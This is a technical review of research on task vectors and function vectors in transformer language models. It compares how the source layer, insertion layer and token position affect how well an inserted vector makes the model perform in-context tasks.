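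The result of a layer sweep also depends on how many attention heads the vector is built from. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the function vector for capital cities had little effect until Da Silva and colleagues built it from 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. With the default 2 or 16 heads, a sweep would have suggested that the model couldn't use a function vector for this task at any layer. In GPT-J, two heads were nearly enough for the same task. So when a sweep finds little effect at any layer, the vector may lack something the model needs.

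The choice of layer was especially important for task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues calculated the peak recovery, at the best layer, and the average recovery over all layers. Task vectors often had a high peak and a low average. If a hypothetical vector recovers 80% of five-shot accuracy at 6 of 32 layers and 5% at the rest, its peak is 80% but its average is only 19%. A researcher who tested it at one random layer would probably conclude that it didn't work.

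The best layer for function vectors also varied widely between models and tasks, so Todd and colleagues' rule of one third is at most a starting point for a search. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' depth, number of heads, vocabulary size and other features, but found no clear pattern that explained which models responded. However, task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models they tested with at least 13 billion parameters. Training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning, tended to help function vectors and hurt task vectors.

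### The sweeps compared

The depth percentages in this table are the insertion layer divided by the number of layers. The entry for Wang and colleagues gives the range they searched because they don't report a full curve.

| Study | Models (layers) | Tasks | Way of inserting | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendel and colleagues | LLaMA 7B (32), 13B (40), 30B (60) | 18 tasks with one-token answers | Replace the state at the last token | An intermediate peak in all three, with no percentage given |
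| Todd and colleagues | GPT-J (28), GPT-NeoX (44), Llama 2 70B (80) | Six word tasks | Add a function vector at the last token | Early-middle layers, with a sharp fall later; main tests at 32–34% |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B (26), 9B (42), 27B (46); Llama 3.2 1B (16), 3B (28); Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (32) | Ten word and character tasks | Add a scaled function vector from one prompt at the last token | Searched up to 31–35% in four models and 68–69% in two |
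| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B (28) | Six instructions for whole responses | Steer the base model with a vector from the instruction-tuned one | Middle-to-late layers, with no percentage given |
| Da Silva and colleagues, function vectors | 36 models (26–80) | Word pairs and translation | Add a scaled function vector | Vary widely; some models respond poorly at every layer |
| Da Silva and colleagues, task vectors | 29 models (28–80) | Word pairs and translation | Replace the state | Often a high peak but a low average over layers |

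Da Silva and colleagues tested fewer models with task vectors because software changes prevented them from running that method on Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They also tested the largest model in any of these sweeps, Qwen2 72B, which has 80 layers. All the models in the table, even those in the two 2026 papers, date from 2024 or earlier, so these sweeps don't show whether the pattern holds in newer models.

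## Does it matter which layer the vector was taken from?

The source layer matters, and at least for task vectors, it is probably the main reason that scores are low at early layers. In Hendel and colleagues' sweep, the source layer and the insertion layer changed together, so either could have caused a low score at an early layer. Function vectors and learned task vectors help separate the two effects, because neither kind of vector depends on what the model has computed by the insertion layer.

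### What an early state is missing

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) lists the ten attention heads used to build Todd and colleagues' function vectors in GPT-J. Two are in layer 8, two in layer 9, one each in layers 11 to 15, and one in layer 24. On an ordinary few-shot prompt, the state after layer 9 can therefore contain the output of only four of these heads, and the state after layer 12 the output of six. A function vector inserted at layer 9 contains the outputs of all ten.

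The missing heads may explain why the averaged state did so much worse than the function vector in GPT-J, but the state also differs by containing everything else the model added at that position. To separate the two effects, one could build a vector from only the four heads in layers 8 and 9 and insert it at layer 9. If this vector did about as badly as the averaged state, the missing heads would be the main problem.

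*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) also finds that early states are incomplete. In its experiments, the early layers are still computing general statistics, and the model has a full summary of the context only in the middle layers. A source layer can also be too late, because the last layers, which probably still hold the task, re-encode it for predicting the next token, and a linear projection no longer recovers it as a separate direction.

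### Early insertion with a learned vector

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, avoid the source layer altogether. They add a vector θ to the last token's state at one layer of a zero-shot prompt, keep the model's weights fixed, and adjust θ by gradient descent to minimise

−log P(y | x, θ)

where x is the query and y is the right answer. They train a separate vector for each insertion layer.

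They compared these learned task vectors with both kinds of extracted vector in Llama 3.1 8B, on three word tasks and four classification tasks. To insert the extracted task vector, they added the difference between the few-shot state and the zero-shot state h. This replaces the zero-shot state with the few-shot state, since h + (h_few-shot − h) = h_few-shot.

On average, the learned vector was more accurate than either extracted vector at every layer. At early layers, it matched or exceeded the accuracy the model reached with eight demonstrations. In a separate test on SST-2, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, a learned vector at layer 0 reached 92.9% accuracy.

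The layers above can therefore do these tasks with a vector inserted near the bottom of the network. But gradient descent might find a vector unlike any the model forms from demonstrations, so this result doesn't show that a task vector taken from a middle layer would still work if inserted there.

Function vectors provide some evidence for that, since six of the ten heads in GPT-J write after layer 9. But they seem to be most accurate when inserted at about one third of the model's depth, so very early insertion may still lower accuracy. The vector could be the wrong size for the early states, or the additional layers could distort it.

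### What a full grid would show

A more direct test would vary the source layer and the insertion layer independently. Let Acc(s, i) be the accuracy when the state comes from layer s and is inserted at layer i. Hendel and colleagues measured only Acc(L, L), where the two layers are the same. The grid below shows invented values for a 28-layer model with a zero-shot accuracy of 5%, with the same-layer cases in bold.

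| Source layer | Inserted at 3 | At 8 | At 13 | At 18 | At 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | **5** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 30 | **32** | 26 | 11 | 5 |
| 13 | 66 | 70 | **60** | 20 | 6 |
| 18 | 64 | 68 | 61 | **22** | 6 |
| 23 | 55 | 60 | 54 | 19 | **6** |

A vector taken from layer 13 works better when inserted at layer 3 (66%) or layer 8 (70%) than at layer 13 itself (60%). The low scores at the start of the diagonal (5, 32, 60, 22, 6) therefore come from the source layer, and the diagonal alone would wrongly suggest that layer 13 is the best place to insert a vector and that layer 3 is useless. The fall at layers 18 and 23 comes from the insertion layer, because it appears in every row where insertion at earlier layers had any success.

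Now suppose that every row were 5, 32, 60, 22, 6. The source layer would then make no difference, and the early edge would come entirely from the insertion layer. The diagonal would be the same in both grids, so a diagonal sweep can't distinguish them.

If layers at different depths encode the task differently, moving a vector up or down would harm it, and high accuracy might appear only near the diagonal. A simpler cause could produce the same pattern. If states grow with depth, a state from layer 23 may be far longer than any the model normally has at layer 3, and the next few layers would barely change it. Rescaling each state to the usual length at its insertion layer would be sensible before concluding that the encodings differ.

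Neither of the 2023 papers reports a grid like this for task vectors. With 50 queries per cell, a full grid for GPT-J would take only 28 × 28 × 50 = 39,200 runs, about a fifth as many as Todd and colleagues needed to score the model's heads.

### Grids for other kinds of information

In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) varied the source and insertion layers separately, but they transferred facts and predictions instead of tasks. In one experiment, they took GPT-J's state at the end of a name such as "United States" and used it to replace the state at the placeholder in a prompt such as "The largest city in x". They tried every pair of layers and counted a source state as successful if inserting it at one or more layers produced the right answer within 20 tokens.

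This scoring rule shows what the source states contain but gives little information about where to insert them. For example, the method averaged 47.8% across source layers on naming a company's chief executive, compared with 5.0% for a classifier trained on the same states. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested 12 kinds of fact, and the method did worse than the classifier almost only at late source layers. They suggest that late states have shifted towards predicting the next token, which agrees with the re-encoding described in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*.

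Another experiment varied both the source layer and the insertion layer. It moved hidden states from a smaller model into a larger one of the same family, using a trained mapping between their layers, to transfer next-token predictions. Precision was highest when the two layers were at matching depths, and inserting into early layers of the larger model worked best. Task vectors might also work best at matching depths, which would weaken the case that the source alone explains the advantage of early layers. This evidence is indirect because the states were moved between two models and carried no task.

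*Patchscopes* also contains a real example of a misleading diagonal, where the source and insertion layers are the same. Vicuna 13B had to describe the person or thing the inserted state represented. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", it answered "Country in the United Kingdom" when given the states from layers 1 and 2. It described the title when given those from layers 4 and 5, and described Diana herself only when given the one from layer 6.

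Across many names, the descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers, then slowly became less similar. The rise is consistent with a source state that is still forming. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the fall comes from the insertion instead, because when a vector is inserted at a late layer, the placeholder's own states remain in the layers below, and the tokens that the model generates next can still attend to them.

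### Spreading the function vector over several layers

A function vector combines the average outputs of attention heads from several layers, so inserting it at one layer puts most of those outputs at a different layer from the one that produced them. Pham and colleagues compared this with a distributed function vector, which inserts each head's average output at that head's own location.

Suppose head A in layer 8 writes (1, 3) and head C in layer 14 writes (−1, 2). The summed vector adds (0, 5) at one layer, such as layer 9. The distributed version adds (1, 3) at layer 8 and (−1, 2) at layer 14. The total is the same, but layers 10 to 13 receive (0, 5) in the first case and only (1, 3) in the second, so their outputs may differ.

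The distributed version was more accurate than the summed vector in all six of Pham and colleagues' comparisons (three models, with two ways of choosing the top 20 heads), even though they searched for the summed vector's best layer. The distributed version needs no such search.

Pham and colleagues also examined the model's errors on antonyms when they used distributed insertion and heads chosen by relevance propagation. Of 41 wrong answers, 26 were synonyms of the right answer (such as "bad" for "evil") or plausible beginnings of a valid antonym. Counting those 26 as correct gives an accuracy of 96%, which implies roughly 89% when they are counted as wrong. In another example, the model answered in English with the standard function vector but continued in Spanish with their method. That comparison changes both the heads and the insertion method, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of distributing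 the insertion.

Todd and colleagues found no overall advantage from separate insertion in GPT-J. Pham and colleagues' result may have differed because they used instructions instead of demonstrations. But Adler and colleagues found an advantage even with vectors extracted from demonstrations, in Gemma 2 2B, which makes that explanation less likely. Averaged over six tasks and several settings, their accuracy was 57.0% with separate insertion and 44.2% with the summed vector.

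A comparison between two sets of heads counts against the idea that summing hurts because it adds the heads' outputs at the wrong layer. Adler and colleagues chose one set by Todd and colleagues' causal score, and these heads were mostly in layers 12 to 15. They chose the other by how much each head's output on the task differs from its typical output on ordinary text, and these were mostly in layers 6 to 9. If the wrong layer were the problem, summing should hurt the later heads more, since they were much further from the single insertion layer. Performance fell by 12.5 percentage points for the later heads and 13.0 for the earlier ones.

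The choice between these sets mattered much more on individual tasks. The table gives accuracy with separate insertion, after subtracting each head's typical output.

| Task in Gemma 2 2B | Heads mostly in layers 12–15 | Heads mostly in layers 6–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 86% | 79% |
| Capital cities | 88% | 19% |
| Past tense | 89% | 97% |
| Languages | 32% | 60% |
| Currencies | 76% | 0% |
| Translation | 24% | 71% |

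Each head acted at its usual depth, so moving the vectors can't have caused the failures. The later set of heads seems to contain the information useful for capitals and currencies, and the earlier set the information useful for translation. Depth may not explain this difference, since the two methods also select heads that do different things. In GPT-J, the two selections shared four to seven of their ten heads and did about equally well on all three tasks tested, while ten random heads scored at most 1%.

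Yang and colleagues inserted a copy of the whole function vector at every fourth layer, rather than spreading its parts. Extracted vectors worked no better when inserted at multiple sites than at one. Learned vectors did improve when each layer had its own, but adding them at many layers and many positions at once lowered accuracy below that of a single insertion. Yang and colleagues suspect overfitting on the simple word tasks.

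*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes another approach, which adds a weighted mixture of attention and MLP outputs at every layer. Its comparison used 32 labelled examples to choose the layer or set of heads for methods that require such a choice. With so few examples, the chosen layer could easily be wrong. Distributed insertion avoids choosing a layer, although the researcher still has to select the heads.

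### Choosing sites in models that process images

Ma, Gou and colleagues (2025), in *Where and What Matters*, choose both the heads and the vectors for models that take images and text. They run queries with and without demonstrations and measure how much each head's output changes:

Δ(ℓ,j) = average of ‖a(ℓ,j) with demonstrations − a(ℓ,j) without‖

The method keeps the heads with the largest changes, 64 in the standard setup. For each head, it groups the outputs from many few-shot prompts into 16 clusters and uses reinforcement learning to select the cluster centre that gives the best answers. At test time, that centre replaces the head's output.

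On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, this raised Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy from 35.2% to 58.3%. An earlier method that searched for good sites but used fixed average vectors reached 45.6%. Ma and colleagues' search took 88 seconds, compared with 6,000 for the earlier method.

The heads with the largest changes were consistent within a model and task but differed across models and tasks. Using more heads helped only up to a point, and accuracy fell sharply beyond about 300. Each vector goes back into the head it came from, so these experiments don't test whether it would work better at another depth.

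## Why does an extracted vector stop working when it is inserted late?

The cause seems to differ between task vectors and function vectors. A task vector from a late layer already contains the answer to the dummy query, so replacing the arrow's state with it imposes that answer on the new prompt. A function vector contains no such answer, and probably fails because the layers above can no longer convert it into the right word. However, Yang and colleagues trained vectors that still work in late layers. Much of their evidence comes from tasks with only a few possible answers, which may need less conversion.

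### Four explanations and their predictions

Hendel and colleagues didn't explain how a model uses a task vector, so a vector inserted late could fail for several reasons. Suppose we replace the hidden state at the arrow in "awake →" with an antonym vector at layer 24 of 28, and the model doesn't answer "asleep".

The heads and MLPs that would use the vector to produce the answer may have already run. If the components that respond to "give the opposite" are all below layer 24, a vector inserted at layer 24 reaches none of them. Even if some remain, finding "asleep" and raising its score may take more steps than the last four layers allow. If the vector replaces the arrow's state, it may overwrite information about the query with the answer to the dummy query. Or the residual stream's norm may have grown so large by layer 24 that adding a vector of fixed length hardly changes its direction.

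| Explanation | Output after a late insertion | Does a longer vector help? | Can a vector trained for that layer work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The readers have already run | Same as without the vector | No | Only if it doesn't need those readers |
| Too few layers remain | Some movement towards the right word | Partly | Yes, if it starts closer to its final form |
| The dummy answer overwrites the query | The dummy query's answer | No | Yes, if it adds to the state instead of replacing it |
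| The stream has grown | Nearly the same as without the vector | Yes | Yes, if training makes it long enough |

More than one of these can be true at once. Overwriting is the easiest to test because it predicts a specific wrong answer.

### A late state contains the other prompt's answer

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) observed this wrong answer in translation. They gave Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, pairs of prompts with five demonstrations each. In one pair, the model had to translate the German word for "book" into Italian in the source prompt, and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in the target prompt. They copied the last token's state from the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time, and averaged the results over 200 pairs.

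| Layer of the replacement | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

At layers 12 to 16, the copied state acts as a task vector should, changing the output language without changing the query. From about layer 17, it makes the model output the source prompt's answer. In Hendel and colleagues' example, the equivalent error would be "Purple", the answer for the dummy query "Plum". Counting how often "Purple" appears among the wrong answers at late layers would test this explanation directly on their task vectors.

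Replacing the state at layers 0 to 11 had no effect, but a task vector might still work there. Unlike a zero-shot prompt, the target prompt still had demonstrations, so later layers could read the output language from them again. The result at late layers should carry over better to zero-shot prompts, because a state that already makes the Italian word for "book" a likely output would do so there too.

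The same order appears in a wider range of models. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, studied 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters on tasks such as answering a question about a short story. When they copied a middle-layer state from a prompt that asked for the story's city into a prompt with a different story and a different question, the model named the city in the second story. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the expected answer kept more than 70% of its usual probability. Variengien and Winsor conclude that the middle layers at the last token process the request and the late layers retrieve the answer. A state copied after the retrieval would therefore contain an answer as well as a request.

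This explanation doesn't work for function vectors. Todd and colleagues average over many queries, so a function vector doesn't carry a single dummy answer. Adding the vector to the state for "awake" also keeps that state as part of the sum.

Overwriting can go unnoticed in tasks with few answers. If a task has two equally common answers, the dummy query's answer is also right for the real query about half the time. A task vector inserted at the last layer would then score about 50% even though the model does not apply the task to the real query.

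### The residual stream grows

The residual stream tends to grow because each layer adds to it. Suppose that every addition has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. After *n* additions, the stream has length √n, and another vector of length 1 turns it by

angle = arctan(1/√n)

The same vector turns the state by 14° after 16 additions but by only 7° after 64. After normalisation, the next layer receives mostly the state's direction.

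Real models could compensate by making later additions longer. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that this is discouraged by weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights during training. On ten maths problems, they found that the length of the stream in Llama 3.1 70B grew rapidly, while the lengths of the layers' outputs grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, a layer's contribution was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers.

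The growth of the residual stream may not be why a function vector stops working when it is inserted late. Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers one at a time and found that late layers mattered about as much for the model's prediction as earlier ones. So an addition that is small relative to the stream can still change the output if it points in a useful direction.

The growth in vector length across layers also doesn't explain why task vectors fail at late layers in Hendel and colleagues' sweep. Each vector was inserted at the same layer it was taken from, so its length was already normal for that layer.

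A simple test would be to lengthen a function vector at each late layer and see whether accuracy recovers. Da Silva and colleagues included such settings in their search, but their percentages reflect only the best setting for each model and task, so they don't show how much lengthening helped at late layers. Even if accuracy recovered, the vector's direction could still matter, because lengthening the vector also strengthens any direct effect it has on the word scores.

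### What the late layers still do

Csordás and colleagues' layer-skipping experiment also offers evidence about whether the layers after a late insertion can use the vector. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the outputs of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often changed them considerably, which suggests that later layers build on its output. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, so the late layers seem to work mostly independently of each other, each adjusting the prediction a little.

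The logit lens's top five words start to overlap strongly with the model's final top five at around the same depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mainly refines the probabilities of the next word.

This is a problem if the model needs several steps to use the vector, each depending on the one before. To answer "asleep", one layer might combine "awake" with "opposites", and later layers might turn the result into a score for a particular word. A vector inserted halfway up Llama 3.1 70B still has 40 layers above it, but if those layers hardly use each other's outputs, they may be no better at a chain of steps than a handful of earlier layers.

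The query may also be harder to use in late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, Csordás and colleagues replaced the state at one token with an uninformative average after a given layer, and measured how much the answer changed. In an arithmetic example, replacing any token's state mattered until about the middle of the model and had little effect after that. The pattern was less clear for a question that required two facts, but replacements in the second half again had little effect. If task vectors behave similarly, replacing the arrow's state would work less well in the upper half, because a head has to fetch "awake" again from that word's position. Adding a vector depends less on this, since the arrow's state may already contain the query.

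All of this evidence is indirect, because Csordás and colleagues didn't insert any task vectors. If late layers don't use the query in an ordinary run, that might be only because the model has already computed the answer. Some of those layers might still use the query if a new task were inserted.

### Vectors trained for late layers

Yang and colleagues provide the strongest challenge to a late cut-off, because their learned task vectors work well at early layers and also work at late ones. They train only the vector θ, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, to make the right answer more probable.

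Training corrects θ by passing the error backwards through all the layers above the insertion. Training at layer 24 therefore finds a vector that suits the layers above 24, and training at layer 8 can find a very different one. For antonyms, Yang and colleagues trained on 240 words for at most ten rounds of 100 examples, used 160 other words to decide when to stop, and tested on another 400.

They give exact averages over the seven datasets for each model's middle layer. Todd and colleagues ran their main tests at a shallower layer, one third of the way through the model.

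| Model | Insertion layer | Task vector | Function vector | Learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16 of 32 | 38.3% | 51.8% | 82.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20 of 40 | 27.7% | 41.6% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 of 32 | 31.7% | 33.3% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 32 | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 of 28 | 42.6% | 19.5% | 78.7% |

With eight demonstrations in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly under 80% on the same datasets, so the learned vector did a little better than the demonstrations.

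In the layer sweep of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy with the learned vectors fell as they were inserted at later layers, but it stayed well above the zero-shot level even at late layers. Their lead over the extracted vectors was also largest there. Yang and colleagues argue that this challenges the idea that the remaining layers can't use a vector inserted past a critical depth.

The result rules out a strict cut-off for all vectors, but it doesn't explain why extracted vectors fail, because training can avoid all four problems. It can find a direction that doesn't depend on components in earlier layers, or one that is already close to its final form. The learned vector is added to the state instead of replacing it. Training can also make the vector longer to match the larger residual stream activations in late layers. Rescaling a late learned vector to the length of a function vector would show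 how much of its advantage comes from length.

### Turning the vector towards the answer

Yang and colleagues examined what happens to a learned vector between the insertion and the last layer. They used SST-2, the dataset of positive and negative film reviews. Their hypothesis is that the layers above the insertion change the vector in a nearly linear way:

final state with the vector − final state without it ≈ W · θ

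Each insertion layer has its own matrix W, which is the same for all prompts. Yang and colleagues fitted W to the results of many noisy versions of θ, each made by adding random noise half as long as θ itself. Fitting W to θ alone would be uninformative, because a matrix that responds only to the direction of θ would fit well.

To test the fit, they used W to find the direction at the insertion layer that should most increase the combined score of "positive" and "negative". They scaled a vector in that direction to the length of θ and inserted it instead. At most layers, the model was about as accurate with this vector as with the learned one.

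Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of this method, but their successful insertions are better evidence for it, because the proof assumes a large sample. The required number of noisy vectors is at least proportional to d · log(2d/δ), where d is the number of dimensions and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 4,096 dimensions and a 5% chance of failure, this expression is about 49,000. They took their prompts from a sample of at most 1,000, so the guarantee probably doesn't cover the fit unless they reused each prompt many times.

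They then split the matrix into two parts, W = QΣ. The matrix Σ stretches or shrinks the vector along a set of perpendicular axes, and Q rotates the result without changing its length. Q rotated learned vectors by a large amount when they were inserted early, but hardly changed their direction when they were inserted late. Decoding an early vector directly gave mostly unrelated word fragments, but decoding it after applying Q gave words related to the task.

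Part of this trend follows from the structure of the residual stream. If no layers remain above the insertion, the final state changes by exactly θ, so W is the identity matrix and there is no rotation. With only a few layers left, W should usually be close to the identity. The more informative finding is that the layers above an early insertion rotate the vector towards the labels.

The stretch Σ can also turn a vector, so a small rotation Q doesn't guarantee that the vector kept its direction. For example, if Σ multiplies the horizontal component by 4 and leaves the vertical one alone, it turns (1, 1) into (4, 1). The vector's angle from the horizontal axis falls from 45° to 14°, even if Q applies no rotation.

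#### A toy model of the late decline

Suppose that each layer turns an inserted vector by 10° in a plane that contains the answer direction. The vector's effect on the right word's score is the cosine of the angle that remains at the end:

effect = cos(starting angle − 10° × layers remaining)

| Layers remaining | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector that starts 90° from the answer | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 |
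| Vector that starts 30° from the answer | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The vector that starts at 90° resembles an extracted one. It has its full effect with nine layers left, half with three, and none when inserted after the last layer. The vector that starts at 30° resembles one trained for a late layer. It has most of its effect when inserted after the last layer, but less with nine layers left because they turn it 60° too far.

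The toy model suggests training a vector at layer 24 and inserting it at layer 8, which would help distinguish between the explanations. If late vectors work because they already point in the rotated direction, the layer-24 vector should do worse at layer 8 than a vector trained there.

It also shows that accuracy can fall sharply even if readers disappear gradually. Suppose "asleep" becomes the most likely answer only when the effect is above 0.6. With six layers left, the effect is 0.87 and the answer is right, but with three it is 0.50 and the answer is wrong. If most queries have similar thresholds, accuracy falls sharply between those two points even though the effect declines smoothly.

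Some layers could also contribute more than others to turning the vector into an answer. If two layers did almost all of this, a vector inserted after them would fail because the layers that use it had already run. If every layer did a little, it would fail because too few layers remained. The two explanations are therefore the ends of a range, and an accuracy curve alone can't show where a model falls on it.

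#### The change between layers 18 and 20

To find the depth at which learned vectors begin to behave differently from early ones, Yang and colleagues inserted vectors at every second layer of a 32-layer model and decoded the hidden states at the layers above with the logit lens. They measured how often the top word was right, how far the right label's score exceeded the wrong one's, and how closely the states aligned with the labels' directions in the output matrix. These measures changed immediately after a late insertion, but only several layers after an early one.

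The switch came between layers 18 and 20, or 56 to 63% of the model's depth. At about the same depth in ordinary few-shot prompts, the lens's accuracy and the alignment with the labels also started to rise clearly above their zero-shot levels. The states that Dumas and colleagues copied began to impose an answer slightly earlier, about halfway through Llama 2 7B. In both cases, the later layers seem to represent particular output words more than the task that produces them. A vector trained for those layers can raise the scores of output words directly, whereas an extracted vector may still need processing that the model normally does in earlier layers.

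### Applying the task or favouring the labels

For some tasks, a vector only has to raise the scores of the possible answers. Suppose that after a positive review, the model's scores without a vector are 9 for "the", 6 for "positive" and 4 for "negative". After a negative review, they are 9, 3 and 5. The correct label already scores higher than the wrong one in both cases, but "the" scores highest. A vector that adds 7 to both labels lifts them above "the", so the correct label wins both times (13 against 11, and 12 against 10).

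Four of Yang and colleagues' seven datasets are like this. Their prompts also say something about the task, even without demonstrations.

| Dataset | What the zero-shot prompt includes | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | "Sentiment:" | 2 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | "True or false?" | 2 |
| SNLI (a similar task) | "True or maybe or false?" | 3 |
| TREC (types of question) | "Type:" | 6 |
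| First letter as a capital | Only the word and "Answer:" | Up to 26 |
| Capital cities | Only the country and "Answer:" | One per country |
| Antonyms | Only the word and "Answer:" | Thousands of words |

The first-letter task also has a fairly small set of answers, so capital cities and antonyms are the best tests of whether a vector inserted late can make the model find an answer that depends on the query. Yang and colleagues don't report late-layer accuracy for either task. They average the Llama 3.1 8B sweep over datasets and give no separate late-layer results for these tasks in other models.

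A late vector could fail completely on two of the seven tasks and still have a respectable average. If it scored 90% on the four classification tasks and the first-letter task, and zero on the other two, its average would be 64%. If it also scored zero on the first-letter task, its average would still be 51%.

In another such case in the paper, the average score of Llama 3.1 8B fell to 51.4% when learned vectors were inserted at many layers and positions at once. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the three word tasks. They don't give the separate scores, but a model that scored 90% on the four classification tasks and 0% on the three word tasks would have almost exactly this average.

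Other evidence suggests that learned vectors depend heavily on the labels. Yang and colleagues took the vector trained on SNLI at the middle layer and used it for the other six datasets. It scored 46.2% on RTE, which shares the answers "true" and "false" with SNLI, and at most 1.3% on the others. RTE has two answers, so choosing between them at random would score about 50%. The vector may have made the model say "true" or "false" without helping it to choose. A vector trained on the capital cities dataset, which shares no answers with the other datasets, scored at most 9.4% on them.

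Decoding the vectors with the logit lens gives a more direct view. In Llama 3 8B, the top ten words for the SST-2 vector at layer 24 were all versions of "positive" and "negative". Both labels would be expected if the vector favours the pair and leaves the model to choose between them. The vector at layer 8 gave mostly meaningless fragments. But in Qwen2.5 32B and Yi 34B, late vectors decoded to mostly unrelated text, so either the pattern isn't universal or the logit lens misses it in those models.

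Yang and colleagues also built a vector from W only to raise "positive" and "negative" together, and it was about as accurate on SST-2 as the learned vector at most layers. For this dataset, favouring the labels seems to be most of what a vector needs to do. Favouring them is part of doing the task from demonstrations, since a model has to learn which answers are allowed. But the result gives little reason to expect that a vector inserted at layer 24 could turn "awake" into "asleep".

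### Linear changes and non-linear computation

Todd and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the decline at late layers. If a function vector acted only by adding directly to the word scores, it should work at any layer. Because it works less well at late layers, they inferred that function vectors trigger non-linear computation in the layers above.

The decline shows that those layers do something important with the vector, but their operations could still be linear. Every step in the toy model is a rotation, which is linear, and the effect still falls to zero when no layers remain.

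Antonyms provide a better argument for non-linear computation. Suppose that without a vector, the model tends to repeat the query. For "tall →", it gives "tall" a score of 8 and "short" 6, and for "short →", the scores are reversed. If the vector adds the same amounts for every query, *s* to "short" and *t* to "tall", the right answers require

6 + *s* > 8 + *t* and 6 + *t* > 8 + *s*

The first condition requires *s* to exceed *t* by more than 2, and the second requires *t* to exceed *s* by more than 2, so they can't both be true. The vector's effect on the scores must therefore depend on the query. Todd and colleagues make a related point when they say that a simple offset between word embeddings can't produce antonyms.

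Yang and colleagues' linear map cannot represent this dependence, because it uses the same W for every query. That works for SST-2, where adding the same amount to both labels can be enough. If a similar map worked for antonyms, it would contradict the argument above, at least for pairs like "tall" and "short" where the model would otherwise repeat the query.

So the two findings don't conflict as they stand. The effect can be nearly linear in the vector for any one query and still differ between queries:

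change in the final state ≈ W(x) · θ

Here the matrix W(x) depends on the query x, so the same vector can favour "short" after "tall" and "tall" after "short", even though doubling the vector roughly doubles the change. This dependence can come from the MLPs and the attention weights, which both respond non-linearly to the state. Yang and colleagues tested linearity only with noisy vectors fairly close to the trained one.

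To test this account, one could fit a separate map for each antonym query, and then a single map for all of them. If the account is right, the separate maps should predict the model's output well, and the shared map should predict it poorly.

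## At which token positions does the vector have to be inserted?

Extracted vectors work best at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. A vector trained for an earlier token can work nearly as well there. It is less clear whether an ordinary task vector would work at an earlier token, because the main experiment on position extracted its vectors from a part of the few-shot prompt where the model had not yet seen the task.

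### How an earlier token differs from the last one

The vector is usually inserted at the last token because the model predicts the next word from that token's state, and attention heads at that position in later layers can still retrieve an input word such as "awake" from earlier in the prompt. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) still takes its function vectors from the last token and adds them there.

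The state at an earlier token never reaches the output matrix directly. Suppose we add a vector *v* at an earlier position *j*. In the next layer, a head at the last position N then writes an extra

A(N,j) · W_O W_V · v

where A(N,j) is the attention that the last token pays to position *j*, and W_O W_V is the head's OV circuit. (This ignores normalisation and any change in the attention itself.) The vector can also travel through a token in between, but that again takes a head that attends to it. If no later head attends to position *j*, or if the OV circuits of those that do discard *v*, the next word stays the same.

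Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) prove in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* that a change made after the last layer can affect the answer only if it is at the final prompt token, and even then it can affect only the answer's first token.

A vector at an earlier token can also attract attention to itself, because the key vector at that position depends on the altered state. Suppose a head at the last token gives all 20 tokens of a prompt the same score, so that each gets 5% of its attention. If *v* raises the score of its own position by 3, that position's share becomes

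e³ / (e³ + 19) ≈ 20.1 / 39.1 ≈ 51%

Gradient descent can find a vector with this property. A vector extracted from the last token of a few-shot prompt may not have it, because there was no later token in that prompt to attend to it.

### Moving the vector to the fourth token

Yang and colleagues compared several insertion sites in Llama 3.1 8B on their seven datasets. For the first three rows below, they inserted vectors at layer 16 of 32, and for the last row, they inserted one at every fourth layer.

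| Insertion site | Task vector | Function vector | Learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Fourth token | 2.2% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Last five tokens | 18.0% | 31.9% | 86.4% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2% | 6.1% | 82.4% |

At the fourth token, both extracted vectors fail almost completely, while a vector trained for that position loses only 5 percentage points. So heads above layer 16 must be able to read a vector at the fourth token and use it at the last one.

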